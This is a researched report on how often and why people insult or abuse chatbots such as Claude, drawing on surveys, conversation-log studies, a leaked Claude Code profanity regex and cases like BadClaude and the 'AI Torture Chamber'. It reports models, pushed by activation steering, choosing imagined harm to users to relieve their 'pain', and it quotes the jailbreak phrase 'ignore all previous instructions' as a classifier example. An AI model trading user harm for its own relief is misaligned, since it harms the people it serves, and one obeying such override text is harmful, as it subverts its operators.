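Among American users, 67% are polite to chatbots, according to Future's survey, and 33% have sworn at or insulted one, according to Searchable's study. The two figures add up to 100% by coincidence. The other third of Future's respondents said they were brief or saw no point in manners, and many of the third in Searchable's study who had sworn at or insulted a chatbot may say "please" most days.

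TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cites Tidio's survey for the claim that users can be both polite and rude to chatbots, often in the same conversation. This is plausible, but Fokina's account of the survey has no figures on politeness, and those in TechRadar's article come from Future. Combining figures from the two surveys gives better evidence. If 70% of a group have sworn at a chatbot and 67% are generally polite to AI, the shares total 137%, so at least 37% must belong to both groups. Tidio and Future surveyed different people, so the 37% is only an illustration. But there would be no overlap only if one survey's figure were far too high for the other survey's respondents.

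Tidio's results alone allow a similar calculation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% had sworn at a chatbot at some point and were satisfied with their most recent chat. Swearing at a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how a person usually gets on with one.

Office workers who say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, but not every time, make up 59% of Talker Research's 2026 sample. They could still have an occasional outburst. A person may also be polite to one bot and rude to another, thanking ChatGPT for a recipe and swearing at an airline's help bot later that day.

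### What recurs across the surveys

Men report more hostility toward chatbots than women do. In Bitkom's survey, the share of men who said they had insulted an AI was three times the share of women. If users were evenly split between the sexes, that comparison probably rests on only about 21 men and seven women who reported doing so, but a gap this large would still be unlikely to arise by chance. In Talker Research's 2024 survey, men were 1.7 times as likely as women to accept rudeness. Men may be more willing to admit to hostility, but NEWStalk 870 reports a gap in the same direction from Searchable's logs, which don't depend on admissions. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly trustworthy for the US and somewhat less so for Germany, but its size is not, because each study measured something different.

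Men and women differ less in goodwill toward AI. In Bitkom's survey, 13% of men and 14% of women had praised their AI, and 49% of men and 47% of women told Talker Research that AI deserves politeness. The gap between men and women in using polite language varies more by country. KnowTechie reports that in YouGov's 2025 survey, American women were 14 percentage points more likely than American men to use polite language with AI, the widest gap in any of the 17 countries. Men were more likely to do so in Sweden, by 13 points, and in Denmark, by five, while in Singapore there was almost no difference.

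Younger people also describe themselves as more polite to chatbots. In Talker Research's 2024 survey, 56% of Gen Z described themselves as polite, compared with 39% of baby boomers, and YouGov found a similar pattern among Americans in 2025. Older people use AI less, which weakens this evidence, because someone who never talks to a chatbot can't be polite to it. But among AI users in Bitkom's survey, older people took more care with their spelling when writing to an AI (86% of those aged 65 and over, compared with 55% of those under 30).

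## What other conversation records show about the amount and kinds of abuse

University researchers have also studied records of real conversations. In the study most relevant to Claude, users were rude to the model in 0.9% of Claude.ai conversations in spring 2026. A study of older chats with other models flagged about 5% of messages, but most of those contained requests for sexual or hateful writing, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, or swearing that wasn't aimed at the model.

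### Rude conversations on Claude.ai

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic had sampled at random from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. They mainly wanted to know how people work with AI, and tone was one of 17 things they measured. A Claude model read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it, and Anthropic gave them only the totals.

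The model labeled 81.5% of the conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. "Blunt" meant terse commands with nothing to soften them, such as "make it shorter". "Rude" covered users who were dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning, so "did you even read my question?" might count. About 2,250 conversations, or one in 110, were labeled rude, and most of them were probably much milder than cruelty.

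Users were also rarely rude when something went wrong. This happened in 49.7% of the conversations, by a broad definition that included unclear requests and misunderstandings as well as wrong answers. Even if all the rude conversations were among these, users were rude in fewer than 2% of them.

The share of polite conversations casts some doubt on the surveys. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 35% of Americans said they always or often say "please" or "thank you" to AI, but only 5.6% of the Claude conversations counted as polite. The two groups differ, since Claude has users worldwide, and the model may have labeled a chat with one "please" and nine bare commands as blunt. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people overstate how polite they are, in which case they may also understate how rude they are.

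The 0.9% is less certain than the sample size suggests. To test each question, the researchers labeled ten conversations from a public collection called WildChat and revised the wording until the model agreed with them on all ten. Ten ordinary chats will usually include no rude ones, so this test can't show how well the model recognizes rudeness. Because the label is so rare, more than half of the 0.9% would be mistakes if the model wrongly labeled just one in 200 civil conversations as rude.

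Anthropic has given similar warnings about the tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company's August announcement of the research program behind the Stanford study, reported that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories with real Claude chats. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the tool's published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, and that the original tests did not cover judgments of users' emotional state. Tone is closer to emotional state than to topic.

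Shao and colleagues also mention that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its policies. This probably didn't remove the worst abuse, because cruelty to Claude wasn't against the rules until November, and Anthropic says it cut only material on how users got around its safeguards. The tone label covers all but three of the 249,834 conversations.

The sample leaves out two large groups. It has no chats from Claude Code, where a programmer may spend hours watching the model fail to fix the same bug. It also has none from business customers or from companies that build Claude into their own products, so it misses shoppers who insult a store's help bot.

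### Why most "toxic" messages are not abuse of the chatbot

Much of the academic work on chatbot conversations relies on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from April to August 2023, many from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try and compare models. WildChat has 1,039,785 transcripts of chats with ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024 (Potts and Sudhof, 2026, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*). Both collections are old for the field, and the models in them made more mistakes than current ones.

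*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) looked for hostility in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain about 1.5 million user messages. One method searched for word patterns for eight kinds of mistreatment, including profanity, insults, threats and jailbreaks. The other used labels from an OpenAI toxicity classifier, which come with the dataset.

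The two methods mostly flagged different messages. The classifier labeled only 10.2% of the messages that matched a word pattern as harassment or hate. It doesn't flag a jailbreak such as "ignore all previous instructions" because the message contains no offensive words. It does flag a polite request for a racist joke, which matches none of the insult patterns.

Zeng and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, check samples of the flagged messages to see how many flags were right. A message passed only if the user was speaking to the chatbot in their own voice, which ruled out quotations, fiction, code and insults to other people. Of 78 messages flagged for profanity, nine passed. One of the researchers relabeled 55 of the 78 without seeing the model's answers and was slightly more lenient, but still passed only nine.

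OpenAI's classifier did even worse at detecting abuse. The researchers checked 223 messages that it had flagged for harassment or hate but that matched no word pattern, and only 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the chatbot. Most of the others asked the model to produce something offensive, often with a template that told it to pretend to belong to some group and say something toxic. The classifier is meant to flag harmful text regardless of whom it is aimed at, so flagging these messages isn't a malfunction.

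The estimate of abuse therefore shrinks a great deal as the definition gets closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

| What counts | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Anything that either method flagged, including all sexual and violent content | 4.96% |
| Word-pattern matches, plus the classifier's harassment and hate labels | 3.00% |
| The same, corrected for wrong flags | 0.90% |
| The same, without jailbreaks and pressure for sexual content | Roughly 0.2% |

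The first three figures are from Zeng and colleagues. The last, about one message in 500, is what remains after subtracting their corrected rates for jailbreaks (0.35%) and for pressure to write sexual content (0.32%). It is only approximate because some messages fall into several categories. The 0.90% happens to match the Stanford figure for Claude, but the Stanford figure is a share of conversations, not messages, and measures different behavior.

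Even 0.2% may be too high for ordinary use, since many people went to Chatbot Arena to provoke the models. It could also be too low, because both methods miss some cases. One of the researchers checked 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment. All four involved pressure for content or roleplay, so the check is little help in estimating how many insults the methods miss.

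WildChat has similar problems. Counting the conversations its creators tagged as adversarial or explicit would not give a rate of abuse, since these are mainly jailbreak attempts and sexual requests, according to Potts and Sudhof. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat also contains more heavy users than a random sample of Microsoft Copilot chats. A few heavy users can account for a large share of any unusual behavior.

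Toxicity scores aren't a good guide to anger either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared the toxicity of user messages in exchanges that led to negative feedback with that of other user messages. Messages in the negative-feedback exchanges scored slightly higher in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and there was no significant difference in WildChat. If toxic messages mostly came from users who were annoyed with the chatbot, the gap should have been much larger.

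### Forms of abuse

People were abusing chatbots long before ChatGPT. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) cites research going back to De Angeli and Brahnam's 2008 work on how people treat virtual partners, and lists bullying and sexual harassment among the behavior researchers have recorded. In 2018 Cercas Curry and Rieser published *#MeToo Alexa*, on how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment. According to Zeng and colleagues, these early studies often found gendered abuse of bots with female personas, but used small collections of chats.

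*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected abuse that real users directed at three systems: a social bot for open-ended conversation, a simpler rule-based bot, and a system for carrying out tasks. Several experts labeled the messages. The dataset has more sexual aggression, directed at the character the system presented, than other datasets of abusive language. It is unclear how far this applies to Claude, which most people use through a text box and for work.

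Existing software for detecting abuse was also unreliable on these messages. It scored below 90% on F1, a measure that falls when software flags harmless messages or misses abusive ones. That score would be respectable for common behavior, but false alarms can outnumber real cases when the behavior is rare. When abuse occurs in one message in 500, software that catches all of it but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will produce about five false alarms for every real case.

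The abuse in these studies falls into six groups. The rates in the table are per 10,000 user messages in the 2023 chats that Zeng and colleagues studied. The last column adjusts the number of flags for the share that turned out to be genuine. The examples of an insult and a threat are the researchers' paraphrases, and the other examples are invented.

| Form | Mild example | Messages flagged | Estimated genuine |
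|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity in frustration | "wtf, I said metric" | 79 | 9 |
| Insults to competence | "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Slurs and attacks on identity | "go back to your own country, robot" | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Sexual harassment | "what are you wearing?" | 45 | 32, including requests for erotica |
| Threats | "shut up or I'll delete you" | 2.3 | 1.1 |
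| Prolonged degradation | Making the chatbot agree every night that it is worthless | Not measured | Unknown |

Profanity is the most common form of open hostility and the form Anthropic is most willing to tolerate. Genuine insults are less than a third as common as profanity, and genuine threats are about an eighth as common. Users usually can't carry out a threat to delete a chatbot, since a user of Claude.ai can delete a conversation but not the model.

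The figure for sexual harassment is the least useful in the table. The word patterns are meant to catch pressure to produce explicit content, so they match demands for an erotic story about invented characters as well as demands that the chatbot act as the user's girlfriend. Only the second kind of demand resembles the harassment that Cercas Curry and colleagues recorded. The figure for slurs is also unreliable. Only one of the 76 flags the researchers checked was genuine, and their patterns count a common slur against disabled people as an insult rather than a slur.

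Neither method could measure prolonged degradation, the form of abuse that best fits Anthropic's cruelty rule, because both label each message without using the rest of the conversation. "Say it again" is harmless after a joke but cruel after an order to beg, and a classifier would need the whole conversation to tell the difference.

### Which chats turn hostile

Hostility tends to increase over a conversation. Among chats with at least 12 user messages, Zeng and colleagues' patterns for profanity, insults, threats and slurs matched 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Jailbreaks and demands were instead most common in the opening message, often because users had pasted in a prepared text.

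A gradual increase suggests frustration, since someone who opens a chat to torment the bot has no reason to wait until the twelfth message. But most of the profanity matches were false alarms, and some long chats are stories or roleplay that may get coarser as they go on, so part of the increase could come from fiction.

Users were also more likely to be hostile just after the chatbot apologized. Of the messages that followed an apology, 3.16% matched one of the eight patterns, compared with 1.66% of other messages. Chatbots mostly apologize when they have failed or refused to do something, so this doesn't prove that the apologies themselves make people angry. The difference remained after refusals were excluded. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with no useful answer, so users might reasonably feel that the chatbot had apologized without helping them.

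The classifier flagged harassment or hate from users in 0.54% of conversations with claude-1, an early Claude model, and in 7.21% of those with a small model called fastchat-t5-3b. Claude-1's rate was the lowest of the 24 models compared. The differences were largest in users' opening messages, before the models had replied, so Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the kinds of people who used each model. The classifier mainly flags requests for offensive content, so the lower rate doesn't show that people were kinder to Claude.

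*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied chatbot conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online. Participants trolled the bot or were hostile to it in 21% of the conversations, which included cursing, dismissive replies and jailbreak attempts. That is more than 20 times the rate of rude conversations on Claude.ai, but it can't be applied to the general public, because these people had a record of hostility and the bot had contacted them about it.

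The bot's approach mattered even with this group. In the study's first round, 29% of conversations with participants who answered the bot's first question included hostility. In the second round, after changes that included a more conversational approach, this fell to 11%. A count of hostile chats therefore partly measures how the chatbot behaves, and the same users might seem ruder or milder after a new model comes out.

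### What Claude Code's swearing detector can measure

Anthropic has its own way of counting angry messages in Claude Code, a short piece of code that checks what users type for signs of frustration. Developers found it among roughly 512,000 lines of source code that the company accidentally released on 31 March 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that it flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Futurism lists "wtf" and "ffs" among the matches.

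The check uses a regular expression, or regex, a fixed pattern of text to search for. It is in a file called userPromptKeywords.ts, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions*. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the code on the day of the leak in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), told Scientific American that a regex costs almost nothing to run, whereas having an AI model read every message would be expensive. According to Kim, the result is used to measure whether users are getting more or less frustrated from one release to the next, and doesn't change how Claude responds.

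The pattern is crude but suited to that purpose. It matches both "wtf is this error" and "wtf is wrong with you", though only the second is aimed at Claude. But if the mix of such messages stays about the same, a jump in matches after an update probably means that the update annoyed people. The number of matches at any one time is much harder to interpret than a change in that number.

The pattern would be a poor measure of abuse. It would match "This sucks", which is a complaint, and would probably miss a calm order to beg. Zeng and colleagues' profanity patterns work in a similar way, and about nine in ten of their matches were false alarms. The rate of false alarms may be lower in Claude Code, since programmers are less likely than Chatbot Arena users to be writing violent or erotic fiction. But programmers may also be swearing at other targets, such as the code, the computer or the program's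 original author.

The leak exposed the pattern but not its results, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code users swear. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the magazine that a company can collect a signal for one purpose and later use it for another. Anthropic could in principle use repeated matches to choose accounts to review under the cruelty rule. Kim's description of the code includes no such use, and most of the accounts chosen this way would belong to people struggling with stubborn bugs.

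### From rude conversations to rude people

None of these rates measures how many people are abusive. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Zeng and colleagues could not tell whether two insults in different chats came from the same person. They found that 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones, including 191 copies of a single jailbreak template. Those copies could have come from one person pasting the same text repeatedly or from many people copying it from a website.

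Rutgers University's panel of ChatGPT users is better for counting people, because it links a year of conversations to each participant. For some subjects, the published results include both the share of conversations and the share of participants. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of conversations, and 47% of participants had at least one such conversation.

The project doesn't appear to have done the same for hostility. Its front page describes a language model that sorts conversations into 28 subjects, along with reports on health and politics. Its closest study is a working paper on how people react to political answers, which found that users who disputed an answer mostly asserted a view they already held. Anthropic's rule exempts pushback such as disputing an answer.

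Still, the panel helps show how the Stanford figure could be consistent with the claim that one in three users has sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The average Rutgers participant had about 52 conversations in the year. If each conversation had a 0.9% chance of being rude, about 37% of people would be rude at least once (1 − 0.991<sup>52</sup>).

The true share is probably well below 37%, because behavior isn't spread evenly across participants. The same calculation predicts that more than 98% of participants would have had a political conversation, about twice the actual share. Rudeness is probably at least as uneven. Searchable's 33% could still be right if its participants chatted more than those in the Rutgers panel, or if Searchable counted mild swearing that the Claude model labeled "blunt".

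Other sources of Claude conversations don't fill the gap. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of Claude and four other services had made public through links. Users chose which chats to share, and few would share one in which they abused a chatbot, except perhaps as a joke.

Anthropic's August research program included two studies besides Stanford's, each of about 250,000 conversations. The nonprofit METR is using Claude Code chats to estimate how much time the tool saves. More relevant here, researchers at the University of Oxford are studying how people feel while using Claude. Their early results link Claude's refusals and disagreement to pushback from users, and show patterns of frustration and enjoyment similar to those in ordinary web browsing. Neither group had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the program, and the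 early results included no rate of hostility.

Anthropic designed the program to protect privacy, which also limits what it can show about sustained abuse. Each study uses its own random sample from a short period, and Anthropic does not yet support research that follows users over time. Such a sample will rarely include many chats from one person, so it can include a chat in which a user is cruel to Claude without showing whether the abuse continued.

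## Reported cases of deliberate cruelty and of swearing as a tactic

Reports of individual cases can show what persistent cruelty to a chatbot looks like, which the conversation records mostly can't. The case closest to what Anthropic prohibited dates from 2022 and involved a companion app. Two cases from 2026, a cartoon whip for Claude Code and a "torture chamber" for other companies' models, look like cruelty to AI at first sight but aren't good examples of what Anthropic prohibited.

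### A whip for Claude Code

BadClaude is a small desktop program by a developer who uses the name GitFrog1111. On 9 April 2026, HubLens' *badclaude* (2026) archived a description that calls it humorous and satirical. The user clicks an icon to make a whip appear on the screen. Cracking the whip plays a snapping sound, sends Claude Code the keyboard command that interrupts a running task (Ctrl-C), and types a short message to Claude.

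BestHub's *Can a Whip Speed Up Claude Code?* lists the messages the program sends. Each crack of the whip sends one at random from "FASTER" (listed twice), "GO FASTER", "Faster CLANKER" and "Speed it up clanker". If each entry is equally likely, two in five messages call Claude a clanker. The whip appears only on the user's screen, so Claude receives just the interruption and the text.

The project page is plainly a joke. fffonion's copy of *badclaude* describes the five phrases as "encouraging messages", and its plans for future versions include a cease-and-desist letter from Anthropic and a log of how often each user has whipped Claude, for the robots to consult when they take over. The page for GitFrog1111's *OpenWhip* is nearly identical, so GitFrog1111 apparently renamed the program later. SourceForge notes that the program gives developers a quick way to stop a slow or stuck task. Shouting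 at the model can't make it produce text any faster, although it might lead Claude to take fewer steps.

Another developer, ashley-ha, replied with GoodClaude, a modified copy that replaces the whip with a golden wand. Waving the wand rings a bell and types one of seven kind phrases, such as "you're doing amazing sweetie". According to BestHub, it first sends Ctrl-C, which interrupts Claude's work.

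HubLens, BestHub and SourceForge describe what the whip does but not how many people use it.

### The AI Torture Chamber

In late September 2026, people on X began arguing about the AI Torture Chamber, a project in which a developer using the name terrafying ran "pain" experiments on language models. The developer had put the code on GitHub. Koebler (2026), in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, called the project a "glorified text adventure game", but its method was more technical than that suggests.

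terrafying took it from a paper called *The Pain Axis*, by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations. The three researchers looked in 25 models for a pattern in those numbers that responds to harm aimed at the model itself. They then added the pattern to the activations while a model was writing, which pushed its output toward worthlessness and failure. They also offered models a button that would supposedly relieve their pain at a price, such as deleting photos of the user's children or giving the user a painful zap. With enough of the pattern added, the models pressed it. The zaps and deletions were imaginary.

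The torture chamber used the same pattern at different strengths. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) reports that at twice the baseline dose, nearly everything the models wrote read as suffering. At six to ten times the baseline, depending on the model, the sentences broke down into loops. A website showed the output live. Landymore's *The Only Thing Dumber Than Someone Creating an "AI Torture Chamber"* (2026) quotes one model that got stuck repeating "unindulging".

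This could not have broken Anthropic's rule, because terrafying did not use Claude. The experiments used models that anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family and a model from the French company Mistral. An ordinary user couldn't repeat them on Claude, because adding the pattern requires access to a model's internals and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's.

Press coverage nonetheless linked the chamber to the new rule, which Anthropic announced nine days after the argument on X took off. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, for example, mentioned the chamber. But Anthropic's announcement didn't, according to SmarterArticles, and Claude had already been able to end abusive chats for more than a year. The timing is weak evidence that the chamber prompted the rule.

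terrafying's stated aim was to steer models into both negative and positive states and measure what they said and did, which sounds like research. Hawking (2026), in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, thought the website was closer to "second-rate torture porn" than to an experiment, and wondered what its creator was getting out of it. Both could be right, since someone can take measurements and also enjoy the spectacle. If a user put Claude through similar scenes in text and called it research, Anthropic would have to decide whether that was true, probably from the messages alone.

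Only one person is known to have run the chamber, and many more people objected to it. One X user asked others to "mass report this to GitHub", and some posted screenshots showing they had. Ferreira (2026), in *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain*, reported death threats from critics. Others mocked the critics, and Tom's Guide's *An AI ‘torture chamber’ went viral* describes a developer who went on to give the chatbot constipation. Outlets disagree about whether GitHub took the project down. The best evidence is a GitHub spokesperson's statement, quoted by The Independent, that the company had not removed it. The Independent reported that GitHub added a content warning instead.

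### Replika users in 2022

The older reports about Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, describe behavior much closer to sustained abuse. In January 2022 Ashley Bardhan reported in Futurism, under the headline *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them*, that some users were insulting their companions and posting the results on Reddit. One user described routinely insulting the chatbot, apologizing the next day and then being nice to it again. Another threatened to uninstall the app and said the chatbot begged him not to.

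These users weren't trying to get work done, and the first man repeated the behavior over days. But the evidence is what users chose to post about themselves on Reddit, where people exaggerate. Some may have seen the exchange as role-play with a character who was supposed to be hurt. Bardhan's report shows that several people described such behavior, but it doesn't show what share of Replika's users took part.

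This evidence also comes from Replika in 2022, when its chatbots were far less capable than current models. Replika was designed for emotional relationships, so a user who wanted a girlfriend to dominate had an obvious reason to choose it. Claude, which people mostly use for work, has less appeal for such a user, though nothing prevents a user from asking it to play that role.

### Swearing to get a correction

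Some people swear at chatbots because they think it works. The Milwaukee Independent, a local news site, describes users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude who say that a chatbot ignores "that's incorrect" but stops or admits its mistake after "fuck you". One user wrote, "It's conditioning me to yell." According to the site, these users swear for efficiency rather than out of anger.

The article is thin evidence. It doesn't name or count the users or link to their posts. It also cites no source for its technical explanation that chatbots have a "tone classifier" that reacts to uncensored profanity and often misses "f*ck you" with an asterisk. Since the article prints the phrase with an asterisk in most places, readers can't tell which version the users typed.

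The users' experience could be real even if swearing has no effect. Suppose that each attempt to correct a chatbot has a 30% chance of success, whatever the tone, and that everyone makes three polite attempts before swearing on the fourth. Out of 1,000 users, 657 fix their problem politely and 343 go on to swear. About 103 of those succeed, having seen politeness fail three times and swearing work immediately. They have a story to post, while the 240 for whom swearing also failed have less to report and the 657 who never swore have nothing to report about it.

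One user quoted in the Milwaukee Independent criticized the design of a chatbot that ignored a plain correction but "suddenly" apologized and stopped after an insult. The apology doesn't show that the insult fixed the mistake, since Zeng and colleagues found that chatbots often apologize without giving a useful answer. A chatbot may also stop simply because the user interrupted it. This is certainly true with BadClaude, because Ctrl-C halts the task before Claude receives the insult.

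In ordinary English, such swearing is "needless" if a polite message would have worked just as well. On that reading, whether users break the rule could depend on experiments about rudeness that most of them have never heard of. Anthropic's explanation suggests a more lenient reading, because it limits the rule to cruelty "with no discernible purpose". A user who swears to get the right file format has a purpose that is clear from the chat, even if swearing doesn't help.

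A reasonable test of whether hostility was a tactic is whether it stops once the problem is fixed. If Claude supplies the right file and the user spends another forty messages calling it vermin, wanting the file no longer explains the abuse. The test is imperfect because some problems never get fixed and some people stay angry for a while.

### How the cases compare with the rule

The table sorts the cases by the rule's conditions. The last column is a judgment based on Anthropic's published wording and exemptions, not a record of what Anthropic has done.

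| Case | Aimed at Claude? | Repeated? | Cruel? | Visible purpose? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadClaude, used on a slow task | Yes | Sometimes | Barely | Yes, to stop or hurry the task | Permitted |
| BadClaude, used for hours with no task | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps only amusement | Uncertain |
| AI Torture Chamber | No | Yes | Disputed | Research, by its creator's account | Rule does not apply |
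| Replika insults and apologies | No | Yes | Yes | None apparent, unless role-play | Rule does not apply, but similar treatment of Claude could break it |
| Swearing to get a correction | Partly | Often | Usually not | Yes | Permitted |
| The same abuse after the correction | Hypothetical | If it continues | Depends on the content | No | Possible violation |

BadClaude is hard to judge only when someone uses it extremely heavily. Someone who cracked the whip 500 times in an evening would send Claude about 200 messages containing "clanker", which is certainly sustained. But a program chose the words, the user may have been laughing at the animation, and "Speed it up clanker" is much milder than telling Claude that it deserves to be deleted. Using a tool that automatically sent Claude threats and humiliations would be a stronger candidate for a violation, unless the user was testing the model.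 Automation makes repetition easy, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how cruel the user meant to be.

Role-play is also difficult, because Anthropic exempts dark creative themes. A user writing a story about an abused android could produce much the same transcript as a user who wants to abuse Claude and has given it an android's name. Other characters, a plot or requests for revisions would suggest that the user is writing a story. A Replika-style routine of insults and apologies has few of these, but a story by an unimaginative writer might lack them too.

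Some persistence has little to do with insults. SmarterArticles quotes the evidence Anthropic gave in 2025 for letting Claude end chats, which included "apparent distress" in tests when real users sought harmful content. Someone who asks for such content twenty times after being refused has an obvious aim, and is more likely to break Anthropic's other rules than its ban on cruelty. If Anthropic published a count of the chats Claude has ended, it would therefore have to separate these users from those who were cruel to Claude for the sake of it.

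### Why the cases don't give a rate

Bardhan's reporting shows that repeated abuse of companion chatbots happens, and the BadClaude page shows the same for automated jeering at Claude, but neither indicates how many people do these things. The amount of press coverage doesn't indicate it either. At least eight outlets covered the AI Torture Chamber, which was the work of one known person, while someone who torments Claude every night and never posts about it would get no coverage.

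Download figures for BadClaude wouldn't settle the matter either, because they would include people who used the whip twice and then stopped. The log of whippings that GitFrog1111 listed as a joke would be more informative, since researchers could use it to distinguish those people from daily users. They would still need to know what else the user had typed and whether Claude was supposed to be working at the time.

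## What experiments show about why people abuse chatbots and whether rudeness works

Chat records show that people often swear after a chatbot fails, but not that the failure caused the swearing. Experiments can provide better evidence of cause because researchers control what the chatbot does. They suggest that errors are a major cause of ordinary hostility. A large test on Alexa users also found that repeat offenses fell by half when the chatbot changed the subject. Other experiments vary the user's tone and check the chatbot's answers. Insults usually raise or lower accuracy by only a few percentage points.

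### Errors, frustration and human-likeness

*The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments. In the first, 175 people used either a humanlike chatbot or a plainer one. Neither chatbot made errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used the same two kinds of chatbot, but both made a series of errors. Users became frustrated, and frustration led to aggression, especially among impulsive people.

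This is good evidence that errors matter, but people with a working chatbot and people with a faulty one took part in separate experiments, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Everyone in the second experiment encountered errors, so the link between frustration and aggression in that experiment is only a correlation.

Making the chatbot seem human had mixed effects. People who saw it as more human were more frustrated by its errors, but they were also more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. When they got angry, they were less likely to use highly offensive words. A company that gave its chatbot a name and a friendly manner might therefore get more complaints but fewer obscenities, and a count of swear words would miss the increase in complaints.

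The type of failure may matter too. *AI Chatbots* (2024), a one-page conference abstract on online shopping, reports that when a chatbot gave an inappropriate reply, customers were more aggressive toward a humanlike chatbot than a plain one. When the transaction itself failed, such as when a payment didn't go through, they were aggressive toward both. After an inappropriate reply, an apology reduced aggression only if the chatbot was humanlike. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or explain how the researchers measured aggression, so these results need confirming.

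The benefit of apologizing seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that real users were more hostile just after a chatbot apologized. Much of that pattern comes from users who were already angry. The odds of a hostile message were 56% higher after an apology when the researchers adjusted for refusals, message length and similar factors, but only 25% higher when they also adjusted for whether the user's previous message was hostile. Models that apologized more often also received less hostility overall, perhaps because they were better models or had calmer users. To find out what an apology does, researchers would have to add apologies at random to otherwise identical replies, as Zeng and colleagues recommend.

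Companies can also reduce anger without changing how the chatbot talks. The Queensland University of Technology in Australia reports that customers who learned early on that a human could step in were less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed them.

Chatbot errors don't always lead to hostility. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label 20 pictures with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last eight, and then apologized, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. People gave it more emotional support when it had a human identity, expressed emotion or used emoticons. A human identity and expressed emotion also made them more willing to help it with its work. But the experiment measured kindness, and failing to comfort a chatbot isn't abuse. Mislabeling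 a picture is also easier to forgive than losing someone's afternoon of work.

### Abuse that no error provoked

People can mistreat a machine even when it hasn't frustrated them. Researchers in Japan sent a robot called Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka, where it politely asked anyone in its way to step aside. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, children deliberately blocked its path, particularly when they were in groups without an adult, and some did worse. The robot had done nothing wrong, and the children weren't trying to get any work out of it. However, children in a mall are a poor guide to how adults treat Claude.

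People may abuse chatbots because they see nothing wrong with hurting a machine. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) tested this idea by showing participants 16 videos of people abusing either a human or a robot in the same ways. Participants rated how acceptable, violent and abusive each act was, and whether the abuser meant harm. They did not judge abuse of the robot to be significantly more acceptable than abuse of the human. In contrast, 27% of Americans told Talker Research in 2024 that rudeness to AI is fine, but a video of someone hitting a robot is much harder to dismiss than a rude message. People may also condemn an act on video that they would find funny among friends.

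### How a chatbot's reply affects further abuse

Early research on chatbots' replies to abuse mostly asked people what they thought of the replies. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) had crowd workers rate replies from existing systems, and polite refusals scored well with nearly everyone. Chin and colleagues (2020) compared avoidant, empathetic and counterattacking chatbots, and measured whether users felt emotions that tend to restrain aggression, such as guilt and shame. Empathy did better than avoidance, while counterattacking made no difference. Neither study measured whether people stopped being abusive.

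*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) did measure this. The researchers worked on a chatbot that Amazon offered to Alexa users for casual conversation. More than 10% of its conversations contained something offensive, and the researchers collected 13,276 of these between May and August 2020. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot replied in one of eight ways and used the same approach for the rest of the conversation. The table shows six of the eight approaches.

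| Reply | Conversations | Share in which the user offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why the user said that | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Politely avoids the subject | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Points out that the remark was inappropriate, then changes the subject | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Politely avoids the subject, then changes it | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Sympathizes with the user, then changes the subject | 1,814 | 43.2% |
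| Politely avoids the subject, uses the user's name, then changes the subject | 860 | 40.6% |

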